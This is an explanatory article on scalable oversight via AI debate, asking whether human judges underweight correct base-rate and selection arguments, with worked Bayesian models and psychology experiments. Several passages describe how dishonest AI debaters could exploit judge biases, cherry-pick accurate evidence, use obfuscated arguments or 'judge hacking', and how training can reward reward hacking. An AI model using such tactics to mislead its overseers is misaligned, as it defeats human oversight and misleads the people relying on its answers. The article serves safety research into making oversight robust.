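# Do human judges in AI debates undervalue correct base-rate and selection arguments?

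## Debate, base rates and selection: what the question means

Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Debate works only if correct arguments tend to win. Some correct arguments are abstract because they concern how common something is (base rates) or how a piece of evidence came to be in front of the judge (selection). Psychologists have long suspected that people give such arguments too little weight. It is less clear whether people do this when they judge AI debates, partly because other research finds that statistics persuade people at least as well as stories do.

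### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two debaters. Both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads all of this and picks a winner, following a plain instruction such as that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

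Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports herself, as long as she can recognise a good objection. Debate then depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter.

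One of the verdict's two uses is as a reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a single model on mathematics problems as both a generator, which writes a solution, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model then votes eight times on who wins. If six votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, and training strengthens whatever earned the votes. A judge who endorses a wrong answer therefore teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debaters may also learn to win by exploiting a judge's errors, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI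 Models Do Not*.

The other use of debate is to help a person make a decision. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argue over whether a claim about COVID-19 was true. The debate ran for three rounds, in which a human judge could question either side. The judge answered "true" or "false", with a confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate. The aim in this setup is to improve the judge's answer, and no model is trained. The study compared debate with consultancy, the usual baseline, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In this study, the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time.

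In both uses, pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. This is sometimes easy, as with the passport, but it is harder when the dispute is about how much a piece of evidence should count. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI research, in which a judge has to decide how far an experiment on one AI model bears on whether a different model is scheming (secretly working against its overseers). Current oversight methods assume that a single person can answer each such question clearly and correctly. Irving and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in every point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the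 debater had overstated confidence in it.

### Bayes' rule and the cab problem

To say that a judge gives an argument too little weight, one needs a standard for the right weight. Probability theory supplies it in Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence in the case. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Prior odds often come from a base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group, called the reference class.

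The standard illustration is the taxi-cab problem, here in the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In that city 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identified the cab as Blue, and when the court tested the witness in similar conditions, he named each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue? The base rate gives prior odds of 15 to 85, and the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20:

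$$\frac{15}{85} \times \frac{80}{20} = \frac{12}{17}$$

Odds of 12 to 17 are a probability of 12/29, or 41%. Counting cabs gives the same result. If the witness sees 100 cabs in the city's proportions, he will call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs "Blue", but also 17 of the 85 Green ones. So 12 of his 29 reports of a Blue cab are right.

The correct answer is 41%, but the most common answer is 80%. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, spelled out the appealing reasoning that the witness is right 80% of the time, so this identification has an 80% chance of being right. However, 80% is his accuracy across all his reports. He is right 96% of the time (68 out of 71) when he names the common colour and only 41% of the time when he names the rare one, as he did here.

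In a debate version of this problem, one AI argues that the cab was Blue and cites the witness. The other argues that it was Green and makes a base-rate argument, which is about how often such claims turn out to be true. The cab was probably Green, so the base-rate argument ought to win. But a witness who was right more than 85% of the time would outweigh the base rate, and with a 95% witness the probability of Blue rises to 77%. A judge who ignored the base rate in that case would say 95%, which is overconfident, but she would still pick the right debater.

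### Selected evidence and the five successes

A selection argument is about how the evidence reached the judge. Suppose two AIs disagree over whether a medical treatment works in 60% of patients or in 20%. The debater arguing for 60% presents genuine records of five patients, and the treatment worked in all five.

If the debater drew those five successes at random, they are strong evidence. Each success is three times as probable under a 60% success rate as under a 20% rate, so five of them favour the higher rate by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. A judge who started at even odds between the two rates should end up more than 99% sure of the higher one.

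But suppose the debater searched 100 records for five successes to show. The records would contain about 60 successes if the success rate were 60%, and about 20 if it were 20%. Even at the lower rate, the chance of finding fewer than five is about four in a million. The debater could almost certainly show five successes at either rate, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1 and the judge should stay at even odds.

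Between these extremes, everything depends on the size of the pile:

| Records the debater could choose from | Chance of at least five successes at a 60% rate | Chance at a 20% rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.03% | 243 |
| 10 | 83% | 3.3% | 25 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 |

The judge sees the same five records in every row. In a correct selection argument, the debater supplies the missing fact, how many records the five were selected from, and works out what follows from it. A judge who still treats the five as a random sample commits what psychologists call selection neglect.

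The other debater cannot quite restore the balance by picking five failures from the same pile of 100. Each failure is only half as probable under the 60% rate as under the 20% rate, so a judge who took all ten records for a random sample would multiply 243 by 1/32. She would still favour the higher rate by about 7.6 to 1, although the records provide almost no evidence. The argument about how the two sides chose their records would correct her mistake.

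Debaters choose what to show. Liu and colleagues prompted theirs to open with facts preselected to favour their side of a detective story. An early experiment by Irving and colleagues isolated this selection further. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and made different claims about which digit it was, then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the image. They could not lie about a pixel but could choose which ones to reveal. The judge was another program, which had learned to recognise digits from pixels picked at random, so it treated the chosen pixels as if they were random.

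The honest player still won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels, while the judge alone identified 59.4% of the images from six random pixels. The honest player could answer misleading pixels with better ones and did not need a selection argument. It was particularly easy for the dishonest player to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

### What it means to undervalue an argument

To undervalue a correct argument is to give it less weight than it should have under probability theory. Tversky and Kahneman reserved the word "neglect" for base rates that people ignore or grossly underweight, but milder underweighting also counts as undervaluing. In the cab problem, someone who answers 80% has treated the two cab colours as equally common, while someone who answers 60% has allowed for the base rate, but as if the prior odds were 3 to 8 instead of 3 to 17.

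One reason a judge may give a correct argument too little weight is that they don't understand it. They may not see, for example, what the number of Green cabs in the city has to do with the one the witness saw. Hearing the correct reasoning does not always help. Bar-Hillel describes an experiment that gave people reasoned statements for three views of the cab problem: that only the base rate matters, that only the witness does, or that both do. Half of them chose the witness alone, despite being given the correct argument. It is hard to tell from this result whether they failed to follow that argument or followed it and thought it irrelevant.

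A judge may also understand an argument well and still give it little weight. The psychologist Gary Wells found this in a 1992 study, which English, Denison and Friedman (2022) describe in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*. Participants read about a bus company on trial for causing the death of a woman's dog. Some learned that the company ran 80% of the buses in the area; others learned that a witness with 80% accuracy had identified one of its buses. Both groups thought it equally likely that the company's bus had killed the dog, but those who had the witness were much more likely to recommend a guilty verdict. English and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in their own experiments. This need not be a mistake in court, where a verdict involves more than a probability, and Bar-Hillel accepts that some legal objections to base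 rates are sound. The judge of an AI debate only has to decide which answer is right.

A judge may also hold a base-rate argument against the debater who makes it. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, studied judgments about people from different social groups who do the same thing, such as perform surgery. If doctors are more common in one group, then by Bayes' rule the person from that group is more likely to be a doctor. Participants criticised the morals and intellect of someone who reasoned this way, shared less money with that person, and even paid to punish them. Yet participants made the same judgment themselves when asked. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that they did not object when the question was whether someone was a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. Still, a debater who raises a base rate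 on a sensitive subject could lose the vote of a judge who privately agrees with it.

A clearer explanation might help a judge who does not understand a correct argument, but it would help less if the judge understands the argument and discounts it, or dislikes the debater for making it. In training, the debater loses reward for the correct argument in all three cases.

All this applies only to correct arguments, and base-rate and selection arguments are often wrong. A debater can take a true figure from the wrong reference class. Tversky and Kahneman also wrote a version of the cab problem in which the two companies are about the same size, but Green cabs have 85% of the accidents. A debater who counted cabs on the road would start from even odds and arrive at an 80% probability that the cab was Blue. One who counted accidents, the better choice for a question about an accident, would arrive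 at 41%. Charges of selection can mislead too, and they are easy to make because every debater chooses what to present. A judge needs to be able to tell correct arguments of this kind from incorrect ones. Trusting all of them more would cause other errors. A judge who believed every complaint of cherry-picking would throw away evidence worth 243 to 1 whenever the five records shown were the only five that existed.

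## Theory: what debate requires of its judge

Irving and colleagues expect two debaters who play optimally to end up honest if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Each tries to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because the opponent would expose a lie and win. This reasoning assumes that the judge sides with the refutation once she has heard it, which is less obvious when the refutation is an argument about probability.

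### What the judge has to be able to do

The judge need not be able to answer the question herself. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below an enormous number. Alice states a total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up some figures and check whether that number is prime.

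With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks of this kind could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to get that far. But they infer from it that, above some threshold of competence, the judge is no longer the bottleneck. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

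One doubt that Irving and colleagues raise bears directly on base rates. A debate follows a single line of argument, but many questions require the judge to weigh several pieces of evidence together. A debater could summarize all the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of it. This works perfectly when the pieces combine by addition. In other cases, they suspect that the judge may have to understand how probabilistic reasoning works before such arguments can lead her to the right answer.

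In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that the success of debate depends on how people reason, which theory alone cannot settle. They also argued that researchers can study this without waiting for better AI, because people can play the debaters as well as the judge.

### When the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, described what an ideal judge would do. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of features, like the pixels of an image, and both debaters know all of them. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, N each, and cannot lie. The judge starts with the correct prior probabilities and updates them correctly, but she sees only those 2N features. Each debater's reward depends on how close its answer is to her final belief, compared with the opponent's answer.

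The truth wins if the answer depends on no more than N features, since either debater can reveal them all alone. With even one more feature, the judge can end up completely wrong in the worst case. Suppose the question is whether ten features are all present, and they are. The honest debater has to reveal all ten, but the opponent can just talk about something else. If each feature is present half the time and the honest debater has five turns, the judge ends up giving the correct answer a probability of 1 in 32.

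Debate does better when each feature is an independent piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \ln(\text{LR}_1) + \ln(\text{LR}_2) + \dots$$

Here each LR is the likelihood ratio of one piece of evidence. Each debater presents the strongest evidence for its own side, and the judge's remaining error is the difference between the evidence that the two sides had no time to present.

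All of these results assume that the judge starts from the right prior. Kovařík and Carey suggested studying a judge with a biased prior, and warned that with such a judge, the failures they had found in worst cases might become normal. They left this for later work, but a simple version can be worked out in a few lines.

### A judge who underweights the base rate

Suppose the judge handles the evidence correctly but multiplies the logarithm of the prior odds by a weight b:

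$$\ln(\text{judge's odds}) = b \times \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The judge follows Bayes' rule when b = 1 and ignores the base rate when b = 0. In the cab problem, the log of the prior odds (15 to 85) is −1.735, and the log of the witness's likelihood ratio (4) is 1.386. The judge wrongly decides for Blue if 1.386 is more than 1.735 × b, which means b is below about 0.80.

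| Weight b | Prior odds of Blue, as the judge uses them | Her probability of Blue | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 to 1 | 41% | Green (correct) |
| 0.8 | 0.25 to 1 | 50% | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.42 to 1 | 63% | Blue |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 80% | Blue |

A judge can give the base rate three quarters of its proper weight and still pick the wrong debater. A judge who answers 60% gives it about 0.57 of its proper weight.

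Such a judge may still usually be right, because underweighting the base rate changes her verdict only when the evidence is too weak to outweigh the true base rate but strong enough to outweigh her reduced version of it. With b = 0.5, she goes wrong in the cab problem when the witness's accuracy is between about 70% and 85%. The range of likelihood ratios that would mislead her is wider for rarer things. For a claim that is true once in 1,000 times, it runs from 32 to 999. A debater who can choose which false claim to defend, and what evidence to show for it, has good reason to aim for that range.

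An honest debater can sometimes compensate for an underweighted base rate with other evidence. At b = 0.5 the judge puts the odds of Blue at 1.7 to 1, so any further evidence that favours Green by more than 1.7 to 1 would correct the verdict. Flecks of green paint on the victim's bicycle might be strong enough. The judge's weight on base rates therefore matters most when the honest side has no other evidence.

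### Why more judges may not help

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for bias. It works well against noise. If each of 101 independent judges is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the chance that at least 51 of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.4^{k}\, 0.6^{101-k} \approx 0.02$$

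A single judge would have done far better than this jury, because more than half of the judges tend to make the same mistake. They vote independently, so they aren't copying one another.

If the judges' weights b in the cab problem are scattered around 1, most are above 0.80 and the majority picks Green. If they are scattered around 0.5, most are below 0.80, and adding judges makes a wrong majority verdict more likely. Averaging does not remove a systematic error, which many judges make in the same direction.

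### What the reward teaches the debaters

Training on thousands of verdicts is much like pooling the votes of thousands of jurors. Random errors mostly cancel out, because an argument that wins 60% of its debates still receives more reward than one that wins 40%. But if judges make systematic errors, training reinforces the arguments those errors favor.

An honest debater with room for one more argument might have to choose between two. One is a base rate that favours its answer by 5.7 to 1, as the number of cabs does for Green. The other is an anecdote, a concrete account of a single case, that favours its answer by 3 to 1. The base rate is the better evidence, but it moves a judge with b = 0.5 by only the square root of 5.7, or 2.4 to 1. The anecdote therefore wins more debates, and training makes the debater more likely to choose anecdotes, even if it knows nothing about the psychology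 of judges.

Anecdotes are even more useful to a dishonest debater, because a large collection of cases will usually contain a good one for either answer, whereas a base rate favours only one. If base-rate arguments stop winning debates, debaters may also lose the skill of making them. Irving and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none left, and then find that lying wins again.

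Whether this happens depends on how large the judges' errors are. Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric aimed at people's biases moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not the side using it was right. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default teaches players to exploit the judge's weaknesses, unless something restricts them.

### Why selected evidence is a special case

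A debater can answer an anecdote by pointing out that it is only one case and that the other side picked it. Sometimes the debater has a stronger reply, which is to prove the facts the other side left out. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, the parties may withhold facts from a decision maker but cannot forge them. A wary decision maker protects herself by assuming the worst about whatever a party leaves out. A naive one does not, but she still reaches the decision she would have made with all the facts if, whenever she is about to decide wrongly, some informed party prefers the right decision and can prove the facts behind it.

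A judge who hears a single consultant cannot tell whether contrary evidence is missing because none exists or because the consultant is hiding it, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In a debate, an opponent would present the hidden evidence, which is a strong argument for debate over consultancy.

In the earlier medical example, a debater searched 100 patient records and showed five successes. If the treatment had worked in only 20 of the 100, the opponent could present the whole file, and the judge could see what it meant without a theory of selection. If the file is too long to read, the debaters could use the same halving method as for the primes. In about seven steps, they would narrow their disagreement over the total to a disagreement over one record, which the judge could then read. Irving and colleagues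 describe this method for averages and note that it makes even simple statistics slow to debate and requires the judge to understand how the debaters divide up the data.

The opponent is in a weaker position when they cannot reveal any more evidence. Suppose a log shows that the debater opened 20 records before choosing five, but the other 15 are confidential. The opponent can prove that the debater chose the sample but cannot show the judge any failures to weigh against it. The judge has to reconsider the five records she has already seen and decide how much less they support the debater's claim.

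As the earlier table showed, the likelihood ratio of the five successes is then 2.7, not 243. A judge who accepts the selection argument but corrects only halfway, on the logarithmic scale, ends up at about 26. If the prior odds of the higher success rate were 1 to 10, she should finish at roughly 4 to 1 against it, but would finish at 2.6 to 1 in favour and pick the wrong debater.

Irving and colleagues found the same difficulty with random processes and left the problem open. A dishonest debater who is asked for a typical outcome of a noisy simulation can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The opponent then has no false step to point to. It could show a second plausible run that ends differently, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair sample.

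Punishing lies does not help either. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the original proposal had judges vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie, but that rule has nothing to punish here because all five patient records are genuine. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can keep winning with accurate statements while choosing among them to influence what else the judge learns. The influence may be tiny in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They are concerned with side effects of debates that reach the right verdict, but a debater seeking a wrong verdict is just as free to choose which accurate statements to make.

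### Few errors in unknown places

In the weighted model, the designer knows how the judge errs. Irving (2025), by then at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), asked in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* what to do about errors that nobody has located.

Irving starts by imagining a procedure that breaks a hard question into a vast tree of smaller ones. A person, whom he calls the human oracle, answers the smallest. The full procedure would give a safe answer but would take far too many steps to run. Debate is a way to skip most of them.

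To be safe, the procedure has to cope with the human oracle's mistakes. If they are random, it can correct for them by asking repeatedly. If they are systematic, it has to find other questions that the person answers correctly. In the cab problem, someone who gives the wrong probability may still know how many of the 15 Blue cabs the witness would call "Blue", how many of the 85 Green ones, and which number is larger. She would also have to accept that this comparison shows whether the cab was more likely Blue or Green. Irving thinks that always finding such a workaround is a lot to ask of any procedure.

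He therefore proposes a weaker assumption, that the oracle is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. In the game, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. To represent the oracle's errors, the game also lets Bob overwrite some of the person's answers with whatever he likes, as long as he commits to a rule for choosing them and the rule covers no more than the fraction ε of questions. If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 equally likely questions, he can overwrite 100 answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still succeeds after Bob's overwriting. An argument with several independent routes to its conclusion may still succeed. The argument for Green in the cab problem has only one route, the judgment that the base rate outweighs the witness, and Bob would overwrite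 that judgment.

Bob's rule would be far too large to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins and asking Cliff whether to overwrite the answer to each question. Testing Cliff on randomly drawn questions shows whether he overwrites too many answers. Irving says one weakness is that Cliff would need to have thought out a great deal in advance.

A more serious problem is deciding which set of questions ε should be a fraction of. People might answer most ordinary questions correctly but get most of the questions trained debaters ask wrong, since debaters may steer towards strange ones. If one ordinary question in 100 depends on a base rate, a judge who gets all of those, and only those, wrong is 99% accurate. Her accuracy would fall to zero if debaters learned to make every dispute depend on a base rate. Researchers can observe which questions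 trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

In a comment, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's. He also doubted that many arguments would survive. In his analogy, the debate is about whether a particular program ever halts, and ε is a fraction of all possible programs. The answers that bear on this one program are a tiny part of the total, so Bob can overwrite them all, and Alice can hardly win unless she can prove her answer unaided.

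Irving replied only to the question about setting ε. He wrote that in some cases researchers could estimate it by getting better answers from larger teams with more expertise and more time, although they would also need to know which questions to sample. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little, an option he said "isn't amazing". This method makes ε about as high as it can be while the system still makes progress, but that may not give enough protection.

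Base-rate neglect doesn't fit his assumption well. His method is for rare errors in unknown places, and he hopes to deal with errors in known places by other means. If judges reliably underweight base rates, that error is in a known place, and a remedy can target it.

### What prover-estimator debate fixes

Debate can also fail with a judge who reasons perfectly, if the opponent cannot find the flaw in an argument. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* cites human debates from 2020 in which dishonest debaters could win with "obfuscated arguments", long chains of steps in which at least one step is wrong but the opponent cannot tell which. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can do no better than guess at random. If one step in 100 is wrong, the opponent will challenge a sound step 99% of the time, and the judge will conclude that the objection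 was baseless.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and does not have to find the false one. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can check. If 100 smaller claims each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the estimator can give each one 99%, which leaves only a 37% chance that all of them are true. The prover cannot gain by disputing any of these estimates unless it knows more about a particular claim than the estimator does.

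The guarantee applies only to stable arguments, in which small changes to the estimates for the smaller claims do not greatly change the estimate for the whole. AISI warns that proving stability for real protocols may be impossible. It also notes that nobody had yet tested prover-estimator debate in practice, and suggests doing so with people in both roles.

This protocol could help a little with base rates, because the estimator does much of the work of combining probabilities. But human answers at the end of the process still determine which estimates count as good. If the person answering believes there is an 80% chance that the cab was Blue, an estimate of 41% will lose to a prover that claims it is too low.

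### Judge hacking and juries

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata took up this remaining weakness in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). They show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro and colleagues report. An adversary can steer the debate towards claims the judge is likely to get wrong, so her accuracy on those claims matters more than her average accuracy. Irving worried about the choice of questions for the same reason.

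*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of checking work that requires more expertise than the supervisor has. Base-rate neglect is a form of biased judgment. Evaluating a selection argument also requires counterfactual reasoning, because the judge has to consider what the debater would have shown her if the claim were false.

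Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest juries as a possible defence, provided the jurors do not share the same biases. Even a jury drawn from many professions and countries could fail if most people everywhere underweight base rates.

Their paper also leaves open how to use the jurors' confidence. Giving more weight to confident jurors makes sense if they are more often right, and Carro and colleagues had their best results with human juries that way. But in the cab problem, a juror who reasons correctly is only 59% confident that the cab was Green, while one who ignores the base rate is 80% confident that it was Blue. If each vote counts in proportion to confidence, four jurors who are right lose to three who are wrong, by about 234 points to 240.

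## Laboratory experiments on base rates

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how far people's estimates move when a base rate changes. Their results give rough values for b, the weight on the base rate in the model above, where 1 is correct and 0 means ignoring it. In the cab problem, a judge with a b below about 0.80 picks the wrong debater.

### Engineers, lawyers and cabs

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that the descriptions were of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man belonged to one of the professions. One description was of Jack, a careful 45-year-old who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical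 puzzles.

By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.44 times the first group's (70/30 divided by 30/70). This holds however strongly his hobbies suggest engineering, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out. If the first group says 50%, the second should say about 84%. Across the five descriptions, the first group averaged 50% and the second 55%. That corresponds to a b of about 0.12, although averaging over people and descriptions makes the figure rough.

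When there was no description, people used the base rate correctly and answered 30% or 70%. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a description that contained no information about the man's profession: Dick was 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so the uninformative description had led people to ignore the base rate. In most later studies, irrelevant details made people rely less on the base rate, but Tversky and Kahneman mention one similar experiment in which people relied on it entirely.

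This could make an honest debater less persuasive for presenting evidence that supports their side. Suppose a judge knows only that 85% of cabs are Green, and puts the probability that the cab in question was Green at 85%. The debater arguing for Green then adds a witness who says the cab was Green but is right only 60% of the time. The correct probability rises to 89%, but if the judge's b falls to 0.5 once she has evidence about the particular cab, her answer drops to 78%.

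Pointing out that the other side's evidence is weak may not make people use the base rate either. Kahneman and Tversky gave 105 people sketches of schoolboys and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely each boy was to be studying them years later as a graduate student. They told some people that such predictions were right about 55% of the time, and others that they were right about 27% of the time. The group given the lower figure was less confident in its first choices (56% on average, against 70%), but its rankings were hardly any closer to the base rates.

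In the cab problem, Bar-Hillel found that 36% of people answered exactly 80%, the witness's accuracy, and only about 10% came near the correct 41%. Most of the people in her study answered as part of a university entrance exam, so they had good reason to try. The most common answer still matched the witness's accuracy when researchers changed the order of the facts, changed the numbers, or replaced the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs". The median was also 80%, so a majority vote of these people would have gone to the wrong debater.

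Medical training did not prevent base-rate neglect. Tversky and Kahneman report that Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The correct answer is about 2%, assuming the test catches every case. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, almost half said 95%, and the average answer was 56%.

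### When a base rate seems relevant

One possible explanation is that people cannot combine two uncertain facts. Bar-Hillel tested this by adding a second witness, who was right 70% of the time. When the two witnesses disagreed, about half of the participants answered 55%, halfway between the 80% and 30% that each witness alone would imply. The correct answer is 23%. When both witnesses named the rarer colour, 24 of 29 people answered 75%, although the correct answer is 62%.

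So people combined the two testimonies by averaging them, and still left out the base rate. As a result, a second, less reliable witness who agreed with the first lowered the usual answer from 80% to 75%, when the agreement should have made the claim more likely. In the previous section's model, the judge handles everything except the base rate correctly. If real judges average, a debater can make them less convinced by adding a sound argument that is weaker than its first.

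Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank facts by how relevant they seem, and combine only those that seem equally relevant. A witness who saw the cab seems more relevant than a count of all cabs. To test this, she rewrote the problem about a pumping station with two motors. One motor had caused 85% of past breakdowns, but a device that is right four times out of five indicated that the other had caused the latest one. The numbers are those of the cab problem, but the base rate now looks like a fact about a particular motor. The median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. She also made the specific evidence seem less specific, by having the victim remember only the sound of an intercom, which 80% of one company's cabs had and 20% of the other's. The median answer was then 48%.

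Those were two of her more successful versions. The seven she built on these principles had medians from 38% to 75%, with an overall median of 60%. Making a base rate seem relevant helps, but not reliably, since a majority vote would have been right in four of the seven.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to whether people see the base rate as causal. The number of cabs on the road gives people no reason to think that any particular cab is driven badly. When the companies were the same size but Green cabs had 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell from 80% to 60%, because people could infer that Green drivers are reckless and that any particular Green cab is therefore a more likely culprit.

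They also describe an experiment by Icek Ajzen, in which people read about a student and estimated the probability that the student would choose a particular course. The average answer was 65% when 70% of students had enrolled in that course and 36% when 30% had, which gives a b of about 0.70. In another version, the 70 and 30 were how many students from each course a professor had chosen to interview, and the average answers differed by only 2.5 percentage points.

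Tversky and Kahneman think both kinds of base rate should have had roughly the same effect. That is true if the student was one of those the professor interviewed. A participant who did not assume this had good reason to ignore the professor's numbers, because they reflected whom he chose to interview, not which course was popular.

### Koehler's critique and the choice of reference class

*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) argues that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy. Koehler's first objection is that people almost always use base rates to some extent, which depends on the task. They use base rates more when they have learned them from experience or can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the other evidence.

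Even the engineer-lawyer experiment is evidence that people make some use of base rates, since the difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant. But for debate, how much weight judges give the base rate matters more than whether they give it any, because a judge with a b of 0.12 makes some use of it and would still pick the wrong debater in the cab problem.

Koehler's second objection is that Bayes' rule shows that someone has made a mistake only if its assumptions hold and the person is trying to do what the experimenter supposes. Base rates can also be redundant. If the witness had already allowed for the rarity of Blue cabs before saying he was 80% sure, a judge who applied the base rate would count it twice.

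The third objection is that base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, a commentary on Koehler's article, Gigerenzer describes needing an HIV test for an American green card. He knew that about 0.02% of German men had the virus. The test detected 99% of infections and gave a false positive for 0.5% of uninfected people, so a positive result would have meant a 4% chance of infection. But Gigerenzer also belonged to other groups with other infection rates, and he wondered which rate to use.

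The choice can matter a lot. In a group where 1% have the virus, the same positive result would mean a 67% chance of infection. By comparison, someone who chose the 0.02% figure but gave it only 80% of its proper weight would estimate 18%.

*Probabilistic fallacies* (1996), another commentary, suggests that some apparent neglect arises because participants and experimenters have different reference classes in mind. Such differences are a bigger problem when the people supplying the figures want to win. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* discusses legal disputes, where statistics are open to manipulation because there is no agreed way to choose a class. Two AI debaters could exploit this too, each choosing a class whose true base rate favours its own answer.

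A judge therefore has good reason to discount some base rates. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the figure of 15% Blue cabs describes the right group, and treats the two colours as equally likely if it doesn't. Her prior probability of Blue should be halfway between 15% and 50%, or 32.5%, and after hearing the witness she should raise it to 66%. An experimenter would calculate her b as 0.42 and conclude that she had underweighted the base rate, although her reasoning was sound.

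Doubt is a weaker explanation for the usual answer of 80%, since a judge would have to consider the number of cabs irrelevant. It also does little to explain the answers about the engineers and lawyers, because Kahneman and Tversky told participants that they had picked the descriptions at random from the 100.

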